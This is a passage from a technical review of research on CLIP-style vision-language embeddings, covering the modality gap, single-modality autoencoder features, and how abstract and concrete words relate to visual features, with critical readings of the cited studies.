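A gap that varies from word to word can change which name a picture gets. If "dog" scores 0.03 higher than "comfort" on the content of the picture, but the modality-specific part of the score is 0.05 higher for "comfort", then "comfort" has the higher total. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove that the order of two candidates reverses only if the modality-specific part is higher for the candidate with the lower content score, and by more than the difference in content.

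The distance between averages also misses part of the gap, because two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still occupy different places. Dhimoïla and colleagues subtracted each modality's average from its embeddings, which reduced the distance to zero and a linear classifier's accuracy to chance. But they could still tell captions from images with 99 per cent accuracy by measuring how far each embedding was from its tenth-nearest image.

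### Why the gap exists

One explanation for the gap between image and text embeddings is that each encoder tends to place its outputs in a narrow cone whatever the input, and two separate encoders have different cones. CLIP's loss depends only on how each similarity compares with the others in its row or column of the N × N table. Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged, so training does little to remove a constant offset. Other researchers attribute part of the gap to mismatched images and captions in the training data.

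Images also carry information that captions omit. A photo may show a sleeping dog, a sofa, a carpet and the evening light, while its caption mentions only the dog. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include, so it can't reliably produce the caption's exact embedding. In *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2025), Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues varied how much information images and captions shared, and concluded that the imbalance in information between them drives the gap. Some separation may be useful. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model needs modality-specific information to do well on tasks that involve only images or only text.

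These explanations can all be partly right, but they affect naming differently. A constant offset doesn't change which word is nearest, and methods such as GRACE, which learns a rotation, can partly correct for the offset. But if captions never mention something, the text embeddings may contain nothing that matches the visual feature.

### Features that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for shared features in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They ran pictures and captions from COCO through each model, collected 600,000 embeddings and trained BatchTopK autoencoders on images and text together. They then gave each feature a modality score:

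modality score = (average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, 0 that it responds only to text, and 0.5 that it responds equally to both. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some features scored near 0.5, but nearly all of the total activation came from features that responded almost exclusively to one modality.

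The strongest features were also stable. In SigLIP2, the strongest 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of total activation. Across five training runs, the average similarity of matched features was 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the top 512. Changing the ratio of images to text in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5 altered how many features each modality had but left the strongest ones largely unchanged. Rare features, such as one for yaks, were much less reliable.

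Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether these features simply distinguish pictures from text by using each feature's direction as a classifier to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Many of the strongest features did this very well, but a substantial number performed close to chance, even though most features were active in only one modality.

The proposed explanation is the autoencoder's cutoff. Suppose photos of bananas typically score 0.30 on a banana feature and captions about bananas score 0.26. If the sparsity rule keeps only scores above 0.28, the feature is active for the photos and zero for the captions. Its modality score is then 1, even though the photos and captions had nearly the same scores before the cutoff.

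Single-modality features can still connect images with captions if their directions are similar. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for each pair of features:

B(i, j) = average of [zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption)] × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The average runs over matching images and captions, z is a feature's activation and d is its dictionary entry. A pair of features scores highly if the two tend to be active together and point in similar directions. In CLIP, a text feature for bananas was strongly connected to image features for bananas on a table, bananas in someone's hand and cut bananas. An image feature for surfboards was likewise connected to a group of related text features.

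The bridge scores add up to the average similarity of matching images and captions, because the dot product of a rebuilt image embedding and a rebuilt caption embedding expands into one term for every pair of features. But mismatched images and captions also have some similarity, and two features that are active for almost everything would contribute to the similarity of matching and mismatched pairs alike. A high bridge score therefore doesn't prove that two features help the model choose the right caption, or that they mean the same thing. Features for waves and for the word "surfer" could score well because surfers are usually near waves.

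### An assumption about shared concepts

Dhimoïla and colleagues agree that a few very strong single-modality features dominate, but disagree about what connects images with text. They attribute the connection to features that respond to both, and the gap between images and text to features that respond to only one. They studied six models from the CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP families, using a million image-caption pairs from LAION.

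They start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption: if images and text share a concept, its feature should have the same average squared activation in both. Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder, here for 20 steps. To favour shared features, they add a second term to the reconstruction error:

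loss = reconstruction error − β × average cos(z(image), z(caption))

where z(image) and z(caption) are the lists of activations for a matching pair, and β is about 0.0001. The added term asks for more than the assumption does. It rewards similar activations within each pair, whereas equal averages could arise even if a feature were active for unrelated images and captions.

They first tested the method on artificial embeddings with known features. When the assumption was true, the average similarity between the learned and true activation patterns was 0.52 with the added term and 0.29 without it. When the assumption was false, the two versions scored about the same (0.81 and 0.83), so adding the term did not seem to produce false shared features.

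But the assumption may fail for real concepts that captions often omit. Suppose a feature for grass has the same direction in both modalities and the same strength whenever it is active, but grass appears in 20 per cent of photos and 2 per cent of captions. Its score, now calculated from squared activations, is 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91. Dhimoïla and colleagues count any feature scoring from 0.05 to 0.95 as shared, so this one is shared. If only 1 per cent of captions mention grass, the score rises to just over 0.95 and the feature is classified as image-only, although its direction has not changed. The researchers report that their results depend little on the exact limits, because most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

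### Removing the single-modality features

To test what the two groups do, Dhimoïla and colleagues set all single-modality features to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining features. They compared this with subtracting each modality's average. The table shows results for two CLIP models on LAION. "Correct matches" means choosing the right partner from 256 candidates.

| Embeddings | Small CLIP: distance between averages | Small CLIP: correct matches | Large CLIP: distance between averages | Large CLIP: correct matches |
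|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from all features | 0.72 | 88.2% | 0.71 | 90.9% |
| Rebuilt, averages subtracted | 0.01 | 89.8% | 0.01 | 91.7% |
| Rebuilt without single-modality features | 0.04 | 76.0% | 0.05 | 89.1% |

Removing the single-modality features nearly eliminates the distance between the averages and makes captions much harder to distinguish by their distance from nearby images. For the small CLIP, accuracy on that test fell to 63 per cent, compared with 99 per cent after subtracting the averages and 50 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that these features account for most of the gap.

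The evidence that they contribute nothing to matching is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, removing them doesn't harm performance, but the small CLIP lost 12 percentage points. The large CLIP lost under 2 points, and the large OpenCLIP model lost none. Across all six models, the average loss was 2.6 points on LAION and 5.2 on COCO. ImageNet classification accuracy rose by 0.7 points on average. The autoencoder had already reduced the small CLIP's correct matches from 97 to 88 per cent, so this test doesn't cover information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

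Many of the strongest single-modality features had nearly identical directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and no two were ever active together. In effect, they add a nearly constant offset to one modality. Weaker features were more specific. Some image-only features responded to badly cropped pictures or logos, and some text-only features responded to lists of names or news. These weaker features fit the idea that each modality carries information that the other leaves out.

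### How much depends on the autoencoder

Dhimoïla and colleagues also divided the part of the total bridge score that involves at least one shared feature by the part that involves only single-modality features. A ratio above 1 means that shared features account for more of the similarity between matching images and captions than single-modality features do. The table gives this ratio for the small CLIP with several autoencoders, and how many percentage points the share of correct matches falls when the single-modality features are removed. The small dictionaries have 4,096 features, about 20 of them active per input, and the large ones have 32,768, with about 50 active.

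| Autoencoder | Small: ratio | Small: matches lost | Large: ratio | Large: matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 0.46 | 13 | 1.71 | −2 |
| Top-k | 1.98 | 5 | 1.77 | 2 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 5 | 2.71 | 9 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 22 | 1.13 | 13 |
| Matching pursuit with alignment term | 4.23 | 12 | 2.69 | 5 |

The ratio ranges from 0.33 to 4.23, even though the model is the same in every row. With plain matching pursuit and a small dictionary, most of the connection runs between single-modality features, as Papadimitriou and colleagues would expect. Adding the alignment term reverses this. In the large dictionaries, an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder relies on shared features as much as the one with the alignment term.

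Even at a ratio of 4.23, pairs of single-modality features contribute about a fifth of the total, so the abstract's claim that shared features carry the entire signal is too strong. The paper also says that the alignment term raises the ratio by more than an order of magnitude across models, but this is true only of the small CLIP. For the other five models, the ratio increased by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

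The two studies differ in other ways, including their captions and their formulas for the modality score. But the variation within this table shows that whether CLIP appears to use mostly single-modality features or to connect images and text through shared features depends partly on the autoencoder.

### One concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, suggest why a dictionary might contain separate features for images and text. For each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they trained one autoencoder on COCO images and another on the captions. They then looked for pairs of image and text features that tended to be active for matching images and captions, and compared the directions of the two features in each pair.

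More strongly correlated features had more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or higher usually had somewhat different directions. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. The angle between the image and text features for policemen was 60 degrees.

A dictionary that covers both modalities must then choose between two baseball features and a single compromise. Let c be the cosine similarity of the two directions. Two features can represent both exactly. A single feature halfway between them loses (1 − c)/2 of each direction's squared length, which is 21 per cent when c is 0.58. Lee and colleagues show that, in a simplified case with one concept, an alignment term like Dhimoïla's makes the single feature optimal once its weight exceeds

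2(1 − c) / (1 + c)

or about 0.53 for baseball. The embeddings are the same on either side of this threshold, but one setting produces two single-modality features and the other a shared one. (The weight isn't comparable with Dhimoïla's 0.0001, because the simplified version doesn't rescale the activations.)

Lee and colleagues prefer to train separate autoencoders for images and text, then pair their features one to one to maximise the total correlation. They tested this by retrieving COCO captions for images using only the feature activations. Without matching, the right caption came first 0.0 per cent of the time, because features with the same number in the two autoencoders were unrelated. With matching, it came first 16.0 per cent of the time. A single autoencoder for both modalities scored 6.1 per cent, or 4.7 per cent with Dhimoïla's alignment term. That last result doesn't directly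 test Dhimoïla's original method, because it used a top-k autoencoder instead of matching pursuit.

The retrieval results support the matches, but the angles are harder to interpret. The experiments with repeated training showed that two autoencoders trained on the same images can also learn noticeably different directions, so part of the 55 degrees may come from variation between training runs. The angle between matched features from two image-only runs would be a better comparison.

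Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept has different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. If the caption leaves out a sofa shown in the image, the two embeddings will differ even if every shared concept has the same direction in both. Matching image features one-to-one with text features has a similar limitation, because an image feature for surfboards may correspond to several text features or to none.

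### Shared features in a model that writes text

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a different kind of system that generates text and processes image patches and words in the same language model. Their autoencoder learns one dictionary from the model's internal vectors for both. With ordinary training, some features covered parts of an image that don't belong together, such as a park bench and some of the grass.

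To address this, they group neighbouring patches that the model's attention links together, and encourage each feature to cover a whole group. One penalty term takes the square root of each feature's summed squared activations, then adds the results over all features. If one feature is active at 1 on four patches, the penalty is √4 = 2. If four different features are each active at 1 on one patch, it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so using a single feature gives a lower penalty. Another term encourages different groups to use different features.

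Although these terms apply only to image patches, Liao and colleagues report that the features' visual and textual meanings also became 3.08 per cent more consistent on average. Language models summarised the images and text that activated each feature and judged whether the two agreed. The improvement is small, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between modalities comes from poorly separated visual features. It doesn't show whether images and text are better represented by different directions, because each feature in a shared dictionary has only one direction by design. The result also comes from inside a text-generating model, so it may not apply to CLIP's final embeddings.

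### Choosing a name across the gap

Nearest-word naming can give a feature the right name even when the angle between the feature and the word is large, because it depends only on which word scores highest. If "baseball" has a similarity of 0.58 to an image feature and every other word scores below 0.5, the feature gets the right name despite an angle of 55 degrees. A small angle doesn't guarantee the right name either. The sleeping-dog feature was closer to "comfort", with a similarity of 0.76, than to either of the words that described it. A shared feature can mislead in the same way. Lee and colleagues show that a dictionary with too few entries may merge two directions because they are close, even if they represent different concepts.

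Bridge scores and matched features can also be used to name image features. One can find the text features most strongly connected to an image feature and read the captions that activate them. This works even if the image feature itself never responds to text. Qin and colleagues instead named features in their specially trained CLIP after the words that activated them. With an ordinary dictionary, that method would find no words for an image-only feature, though a fitting word might still exist.

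An image-only feature is compatible with three quite different claims about the text embeddings, and each calls for its own test:

| Claim | Possible example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The text embeddings don't contain the concept | Bad cropping, which captions rarely mention | No classifier trained on text embeddings can tell captions that mention it from those that don't |
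| They contain it in another direction | Baseball | Such a classifier succeeds, but its direction differs from the image feature's by more than training variation would explain |
| They contain it in the same direction, but the autoencoder missed it | A banana feature just below the cutoff for captions | Captions that mention it score higher along the image feature's direction before the cutoff |

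Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many directions barely separate images from text. This makes the third claim plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular feature, because a direction that had nothing to do with captions could also perform at chance. The test before the cutoff needs only the feature's direction and two sets of captions. A clear difference between the sets would rule out the claim that the concept is absent from text.

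## Why do abstract words rarely match a single visual concept?

It is harder to find a visual feature for "mercy" than for "banana", "baseball" or "policeman", which name things a camera can record. It can also be hard to find one for "animal", but for a different reason. "Mercy" is abstract because it names something we can't see or touch. "Animal" is abstract only in the sense of being general. Every animal is visible, but the word covers creatures that look as different as terriers, herrings and wasps.

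Researchers measure a word's concreteness separately from its specificity. Concreteness is the extent to which the senses can perceive what a word refers to, and specificity is how narrow a category the word names. *ROBIN, A TYPE OF CAT* (Chen, 2025) uses specificity scores that count the broader categories above a word in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, so "terrier" scores higher than "animal". A word can be high on one scale and low on the other. "Furniture" is concrete but general, while "nostalgia" is more specific than "emotion" even though neither word names a visible thing.

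### How people rate concreteness

Most of the research uses the Brysbaert norms, published in 2014, in which more than four thousand people rated about 37,000 English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The exact scores below come from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, *English Words Concreteness Rating*. The ranges come from *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025), which used the norms to choose nouns for a study of abstract words and photographs.

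| Word | Average concreteness |
|---|---|
| lamp | between 4.63 and 5 |
| indigo | 4.36 |
| frozen | 4.34 |
| mummified | 4.33 |
| curvature | between 2.75 and 3.44 |
| contemplation | between 1.07 and 2 |

Average concreteness ratings can hide disagreement. "Frozen" and "mummified" have almost the same average, but the standard deviation is 1.20 for "frozen" and 0.62 for "mummified", so people disagreed much more about "frozen". Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, found that the average misrepresents people's judgments for nearly every word in the middle of the scale. If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3, although nobody thought the word was moderately concrete. Many studies therefore leave out mid-scale words, which makes abstract and concrete words look more distinct than they are across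 the whole vocabulary.

Imageability is a related measure of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. In an older set of norms quoted by Bonin (2018), "table" scores 6.8 out of 7 for concreteness and "heaven" only 2.5, yet many people can picture heaven. Conversely, "hum" is concrete because people can hear a hum, but it is hard to picture. Chen notes that people who rate concreteness think mainly of sight and touch and neglect taste and hearing, so the two measures are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Imageability seems more relevant to a vision model, but the studies below all use concreteness.

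### One word, many pictures

Suppose people illustrate "peace" with doves, calm lakes and handshakes, and a model has a separate feature for each. The word's embedding can't be very close to all three directions at once. If there are k features and every pair of them has a cosine similarity of ρ, the highest similarity that one word can have to all of them is

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]

| Number of features (k) | Unrelated features (ρ = 0) | Partly similar features (ρ = 0.5) |
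|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

With three unrelated features, "peace" can score at most 0.58 on all three at once, while "dove" could score close to 1 on the dove feature. The nearest-word rule would then name none of the three features "peace". But a photo that combines the dove and lake features equally would score 0.82 for "peace" and only 0.71 for "dove" or "lake". A word can be the best label for a whole picture without closely matching any single feature.

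In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) measured how much the images for a word vary. They took about 500 very abstract nouns (concreteness scores up to 1.96) and 500 very concrete ones (4.85 and above). For each noun, they collected up to 25 images from Bing and up to 500 from a large collection of user-tagged Flickr photos. They described each image in several ways, including its colours, textures and embeddings from two neural networks. For each image, they found the most similar images in the whole collection and counted how many belonged to the same noun. The table gives the average percentage. With 25 images per noun, random choice would give about 0.1 per cent.

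| Images | Description | Abstract nouns | Concrete nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 25 per noun | Vision transformer | 2.83% | 26.44% |
| Bing, 25 per noun | SimCLR | 0.65% | 1.49% |
| Flickr, 25 per noun | Vision transformer | 3.71% | 6.67% |
| Flickr, 25 per noun | Colour | 1.70% | 0.95% |
| Flickr, 500 per noun | Vision transformer | 2.27% | 6.63% |

The vision transformer's result on Bing images is the clearest sign that concrete nouns have more consistent pictures than abstract words. However, this network was trained to classify ImageNet photos, most of which show objects, so it had already been trained to group different views of the same thing. The difference was much smaller with SimCLR, which was trained on images without labels. On Flickr, the colours of pictures for abstract words are more consistent than those for concrete nouns, perhaps because people who upload a series of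 similar photos often give them all the same tags.

Images of concrete nouns also vary a great deal. Even in the best case, about three-quarters of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to a different noun. Some of those neighbours may have been reasonable, since a picture found under one noun can also show what another noun names, but the result still contradicts the idea that a concrete word has one standard appearance. Some abstract words do have a fairly standard appearance. Tater and colleagues give the example of "affordability", whose images can look alike and represent the word well. For "allegiance", they found images that looked alike but didn't convey much about allegiance, so a consistent visual pattern doesn't guarantee that the images capture the word's meaning.

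They also tested whether a noun could be identified as abstract from how varied its images were. They computed the similarity of every pair of images and summarised the table of similarities by its eigenvalues, which don't depend on the order of the images. For two images with similarity s, the eigenvalues are 1 + s and 1 − s, so similar images give one large and one small value. A classifier then used the eigenvalues to label each noun abstract or concrete.

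With 500 Flickr images per noun, simple properties such as colour gave F1 scores above 0.84 for identifying the concrete nouns. Calling every noun concrete would have scored 0.86, because only 151 abstract nouns had that many images, compared with 463 concrete ones.

The reasons for the variety are easier to see in individual cases. Tater and colleagues identified five:

- A word may have several senses. WordNet lists more than one for 650 of 918 nouns in the study.
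- The setting may change, as between bananas on a tree and bananas elsewhere.
- People may interpret the same idea differently, as with "equality".
- Popular culture may take over the word, so that a search for "inception" finds the film.
- The idea may have no distinctive appearance, in which case the image often just shows the written word.

Only the last applies mainly to abstract words. It could also mislead someone who names features from pictures, because a model might group images of "intention" by the letters printed in them.

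Thirteen people then judged why pairs of images for 18 of the nouns differed. They mostly agreed about "banana", giving the setting as the reason in 12 of 13 ratings, but their agreement across all the nouns was fairly low (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

### How often SigLIP agrees with people's tags

*Evaluating Semantic Relations in Predicting Textual Labels for Images* (Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli, 2024) tested the vision-language model SigLIP on 1,278 nouns, 371 abstract and 907 concrete, using 300 Flickr photos tagged with each noun. SigLIP scores each possible label separately, and a label counted as predicted if its score was at least 0.0001.

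| Measure | Abstract nouns | Concrete nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Photos where SigLIP missed the chosen noun | 48.87% | 26.93% |
| Share of all user tags that SigLIP predicted | 54.41% | 62.17% |
| Average number of tags per photo | 8.69 | 6.85 |

SigLIP missed abstract nouns nearly twice as often as concrete ones, but a miss isn't necessarily the model's mistake. Someone may tag a photo "peace" because of how they felt that day, though nothing in the picture suggests it. The miss rates also depend on the cutoff, since a higher one would raise both.

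Concrete nouns were again varied. In a subset of 682 nouns, the 300 photos for each abstract noun averaged 751 different tags in total, and those for each concrete noun averaged 747. Tater and colleagues take this as evidence against the traditional view that concrete concepts are less diverse. But this is indirect evidence about appearance, because tags describe everything about a photo. Pictures of dogs can have hundreds of different tags for places and events even if the dogs look much the same.

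### One picture, many words

Conversely, one picture can illustrate many abstract words. For *AbsVis*, Tater and colleagues chose 225 nouns, a third of them abstract, a third concrete and a third in between, and three Flickr photos for each noun. For each of the 675 photos, five people each wrote three abstract concepts that it conveyed, with a short explanation of each. Two vision-language models that generate text, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, also gave three concepts per photo. This produced 14,175 concepts with explanations, 10,125 from people and 4,050 from the models.

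On average, only 10.12 per cent of the concepts people gave for a photo came from more than one person. For a photo of someone looking at a painting, answers from people and models included "admiration", "solitude" and "reflection". For a photo of a street lamp, one person wrote "spring" because of the colour of the leaves, and a model gave "autumn" based on the same leaves.

The 10 per cent figure understates how far people agreed, because it counts "calm" and "tranquillity" as different answers. The two models still agreed with each other more often than people did. About 22 per cent of their concepts matched, even though each concept had only three chances to match the other model's answers, while a person's concept had twelve chances to match other people's. A model's answer can therefore make an interpretation look more settled than it is among people.

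People still found some words more suitable than others. In a follow-up with 63 of the photos, participants repeatedly saw four of the suggested concepts and picked the ones that represented the image best and worst. When Tater and colleagues split these judgments randomly in half, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.88. So people who would have come up with different words can largely agree on which suggested words fit best. A test that accepts only one abstract word per picture will mark many good answers as wrong, though not every abstract word is a good answer.

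### People tag photos with concrete words more often

CLIP and SigLIP can learn what a word looks like only from the images that come with it, and concrete words seem to come with more of them. The search for Flickr photos in the study of visual attributes gives some evidence of this. It began with 500 nouns of each kind:

| Minimum number of tagged photos | Abstract nouns that reached it | Concrete nouns that reached it |
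|---|---|---|
| 25 | 420 | 498 |
| 100 | 304 | 494 |
| 500 | 151 | 463 |

Flickr tags aren't captions, which the next section measures directly, and abstract nouns may be less common in English as a whole. But if abstract words are also rare in captions, a weak match between an abstract word and an image may result from too few examples. More training data could fix that, but not the lack of a consistent visual pattern.

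### What an image doesn't settle

Some words depend on facts that a picture may not show. Imagine two identical photographs of a man riding away on a bicycle. In one he owns the bicycle, and in the other he has just stolen it. No visual feature can distinguish the theft from the ordinary ride, because the pixels are the same. "Mercy" is similar, since it requires that someone could have punished another person and chose not to.

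Even a concrete word's meaning can also depend on purpose and culture. A rabbit is a pet to some people and food to others. Chen used CLIP's text encoder with an image generator and found that the prompt "rabbit, a type of food" still produced live rabbits, sometimes with food beside them. The prompt "scallop" alone produced something that looked like food. This is probably because captioned photographs usually show rabbits alive and scallops ready to eat, so the model has learned each animal's typical appearance rather than how people use it.

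The SigLIP study made a rough estimate of how much of a noun's meaning is missing from people's photo tags by comparing the tags on each noun's photos with the words people had thought of when they saw the noun alone. Of these associations, 46.79 per cent never appeared as tags for concrete nouns, compared with 64.96 per cent for abstract nouns. This difference is consistent with abstract nouns getting more of their meaning from things people don't photograph, though people may also leave out associations that seem too obvious to tag.

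Explanations can supply some of this missing context. When Tater and colleagues added explanations to the concepts in *AbsVis*, 26.46 per cent of the concepts that only people had suggested moved up substantially in the ranking, and 4.23 per cent moved down. Some of these people had drawn on personal experiences that others couldn't have guessed from the photo.

### General words

General words such as "animal" avoid some of these problems, because any photo of a robin is also a photo of a bird and of an animal, but the pictures they cover vary more. Dogs and horses share features such as fur, eyes and four legs, so the partly similar column of the earlier table probably describes them better than the unrelated one. With 25 kinds of animal, a single direction could still have a similarity of 0.72 to each. A dictionary might also represent the category with many narrower features, as when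 feature splitting produces separate ones for terriers and hounds. "Animal" would then correspond to a group of features, and it would be misleading to conclude from the lack of a single one that the model had no concept of animals.

Little direct evidence exists about how well general words match visual features. Tater and colleagues found that SigLIP often predicted a broader word when it missed a person's tag. This happened with at least one tag in 76.40 per cent of cases for photos of abstract nouns and 66.94 per cent for photos of concrete nouns.

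But each photo had more than 70 broader words to try, so it wasn't difficult for one to pass the low cutoff. SigLIP accepted about 28 per cent of the broader words and about 27 per cent of sibling words, which name a different member of the same category. A broader word should usually be true of the photo and a sibling usually false, so the similar rates suggest that SigLIP was accepting loosely related words rather than recognising the general category. (Some of the broader words also belonged to the wrong sense of a tag, which would lower their rate.)

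Chen studied specificity using only the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. Chen tested whether an encoder could distinguish a word's category from another member of that category, for example by recognizing that a cat is a type of feline rather than a type of big cat. As the words became more general, one measure of success rose and another fell, so the results don't show that general words are harder.

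Both measures fell for abstract words, but by similar amounts for CLIP-like encoders and for encoders trained only on text. Another of Chen's experiments compared encoders with human ratings of how far one thing is a type of another. CLIP-like encoders did worse than the best text-only ones when both words were abstract. Chen concludes that abstractness isn't necessarily a greater problem for models trained on images. None of these experiments examined image features, so they can't show whether an image encoder represents "animal" as one thing.

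### Visual patterns without common names

Models can also distinguish things that people seldom name. One texture measure in the study of visual attributes counts how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. The counts can be quite different for two patches of gravel that most people would call rough or speckled. Another measure records the directions of edges in each part of an image, which can separate two arrangements of branches that people would ordinarily describe the same way. A neural network can learn much more complicated distinctions.

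Khan and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that image embeddings will represent things people commonly describe, or even could describe. They therefore trained the image encoder to predict important words from the captions, as well as related words the captions left out. This is a sensible way to make embeddings easier to put into words, but their argument for the training method doesn't measure how much the embeddings contain that people can't describe.

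Individual features provide better evidence. One DINOv2 feature was active everywhere except on the rabbit, and Wittenmayer and colleagues found no ordinary English word for certain shapes and textures. But a phrase can describe both, so a visual pattern doesn't need a common word to be describable.

### Does learning from images change how a model treats words?

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, asked whether visual training makes a language model treat concrete and abstract words more like people do. They compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built from them by adding an image encoder and training on images and text. All four models answered 12,260 questions without images. Roy and colleagues scored each question by the average concreteness of its words.

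The smaller vision model answered 77.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for its text-only counterpart. The larger vision model answered 85.5 per cent correctly, compared with 78.8 per cent for its counterpart. Both vision models had their greatest advantage on the most concrete questions.

PIQA, a set of questions about choosing between two ways of doing an everyday physical task, had a large effect on these results. The smaller text-only model got 35.3 per cent right, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it probably had trouble with the answer format. Its vision counterpart got 71.9 per cent. PIQA made up 8 per cent of the questions but accounted for about 31 per cent of the smaller vision model's extra correct answers. Because its questions are about physical objects, PIQA may also explain part of the larger advantage on concrete questions.

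Roy and colleagues also found that words of similar concreteness lay closer together inside the vision models. They say this effect was largest for the most concrete words, but their figures don't support that claim. In the smaller pair, the average distance fell from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete words and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract ones. These distances come from a two-dimensional projection, but the distance also fell more for abstract words in the original embeddings, by 0.12 compared with 0.07 for the most concrete words. Visual training seems to have brought words of every kind closer together.

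The larger vision model's own concreteness ratings were slightly closer to human ones, and the agreement improved more steadily as words became more concrete. This fits the idea that images help most with words for visible things. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the printed prompt asked the models for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human scale runs from 1 to 5.

Roy and colleagues also measured how widely each model spread its attention over the other words in a question. They expected attention to be more spread out for abstract words, because people often need more context to understand them. The correlation between concreteness and spread was −0.12 in the smaller text-only model and −0.16 in its vision counterpart, and −0.02 and −0.10 in the larger pair. A similar test on Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL found no significant difference between the text-only and vision models. Roy and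 colleagues describe this test as a successful replication in their discussion of limitations, but correctly describe it as a negative result in the appendix.

The Llama results are some evidence that the additional training helped with concrete language, but they don't show how much the images contributed, because the vision models also had more training on text, which could have improved their answers by itself. A better comparison would give the text-only models the same additional text without the images. Chen reports that Yun, Sun and Pavlick made this kind of comparison with older models in 2021 and found only a marginal difference.

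Roy and colleagues examined only how the models processed text, so even a clear benefit from the images would not show whether a word corresponds to a single visual feature. A model could learn to treat "apple" as more concrete than "justice" without having a single visual feature that corresponds to either word.

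## How does a vision model recognise an abstract idea?

Even if no single visual feature corresponds to "justice", an image encoder may pick up something that pictures of justice have in common. Naber and colleagues looked for this in *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts* (2025). They combined several images for each noun, then compared each noun's visual neighbours with its neighbours in text. For abstract nouns, the two agreed more often than chance would predict. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, but describe the visual structure as weak and unstable.

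Simple image statistics may explain much of the apparent difference between abstract and concrete nouns. The best evidence comes from Tater and colleagues' study of visual attributes. Their classifier separated abstract from concrete nouns by how much the Bing images varied. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 with a combination of basic measures, including colour and texture, and 0.78 with the vision transformer.

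Unlike that test, the same study's nearest-neighbour test addresses how a model tells "anger" from "peace". On Flickr, colour alone matched pictures of the same abstract noun far more often than chance, and nearly half as often as the vision transformer did. Colour could therefore account for a good part of what the encoder picks up, though probably not all.

### Concrete cues as stand-ins

Captions give a model relatively little training on abstract words. Ding and colleagues looked up the concreteness rating of each word in the captions of DataComp-1B, the web collection used to train the CLIP model they studied. When they weighted each word by the number of captions that contain it, the distribution leaned heavily towards concrete words. This is more direct evidence than the Flickr tags, although a relatively rare word can still occur very often in a collection this large.

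Ding and colleagues propose that the model identifies "angry" through things it has had more practice recognising, such as fire or an upset face, which they call metonymic grounding. Metonymy uses one thing to stand for another in the same situation, as when "the crown" means the monarchy, whereas metaphor connects two different domains. By this definition, a scowl is a clear metonym for anger because it is part of being angry, but fire, their main example, is arguably a metaphor.

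To test the idea, they collected icons, which have little background to complicate the analysis. They chose words using older human ratings of concreteness and imageability, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A word had to score below 0.6 for concreteness and above 0.4 for imageability. "Chemistry" qualifies because people picture test tubes, while "dog" is too concrete and "truth" is too hard to picture. The final set has 1,355 words and 269,610 icons from the website Flaticon, about 200 per word.

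This selection favours the hypothesis because it leaves out words with no familiar picture. The concreteness limit is also above the middle of the scale, so the targets include "meeting" and "news", which seem much less abstract than "mercy".

Icons also follow conventions that photographs don't. When Tater and colleagues asked people how well photographs in *AbsVis* represented particular concepts, agreement was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Designers draw icons to be understood at a glance, and people rated Ding and colleagues' icons 3.86 out of 5 for relevance to the words they illustrate, compared with 1.85 for random pairings of icons and words. CLIP's training images probably include many icons whose captions name the idea, so recognising an icon may be more like recognising a road sign than interpreting a scene.

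### How often CLIP recognises the icons

The collection has three groups of icons. Most don't contain the target word in writing, 3,735 consist mainly of the written word, and 3,926 combine the written word with pictures. From each group, Ding and colleagues took 100 words with ten icons each. CLIP ranked the right word first for 74.3 per cent of these 3,000 icons and in its top five for 91.6 per cent.

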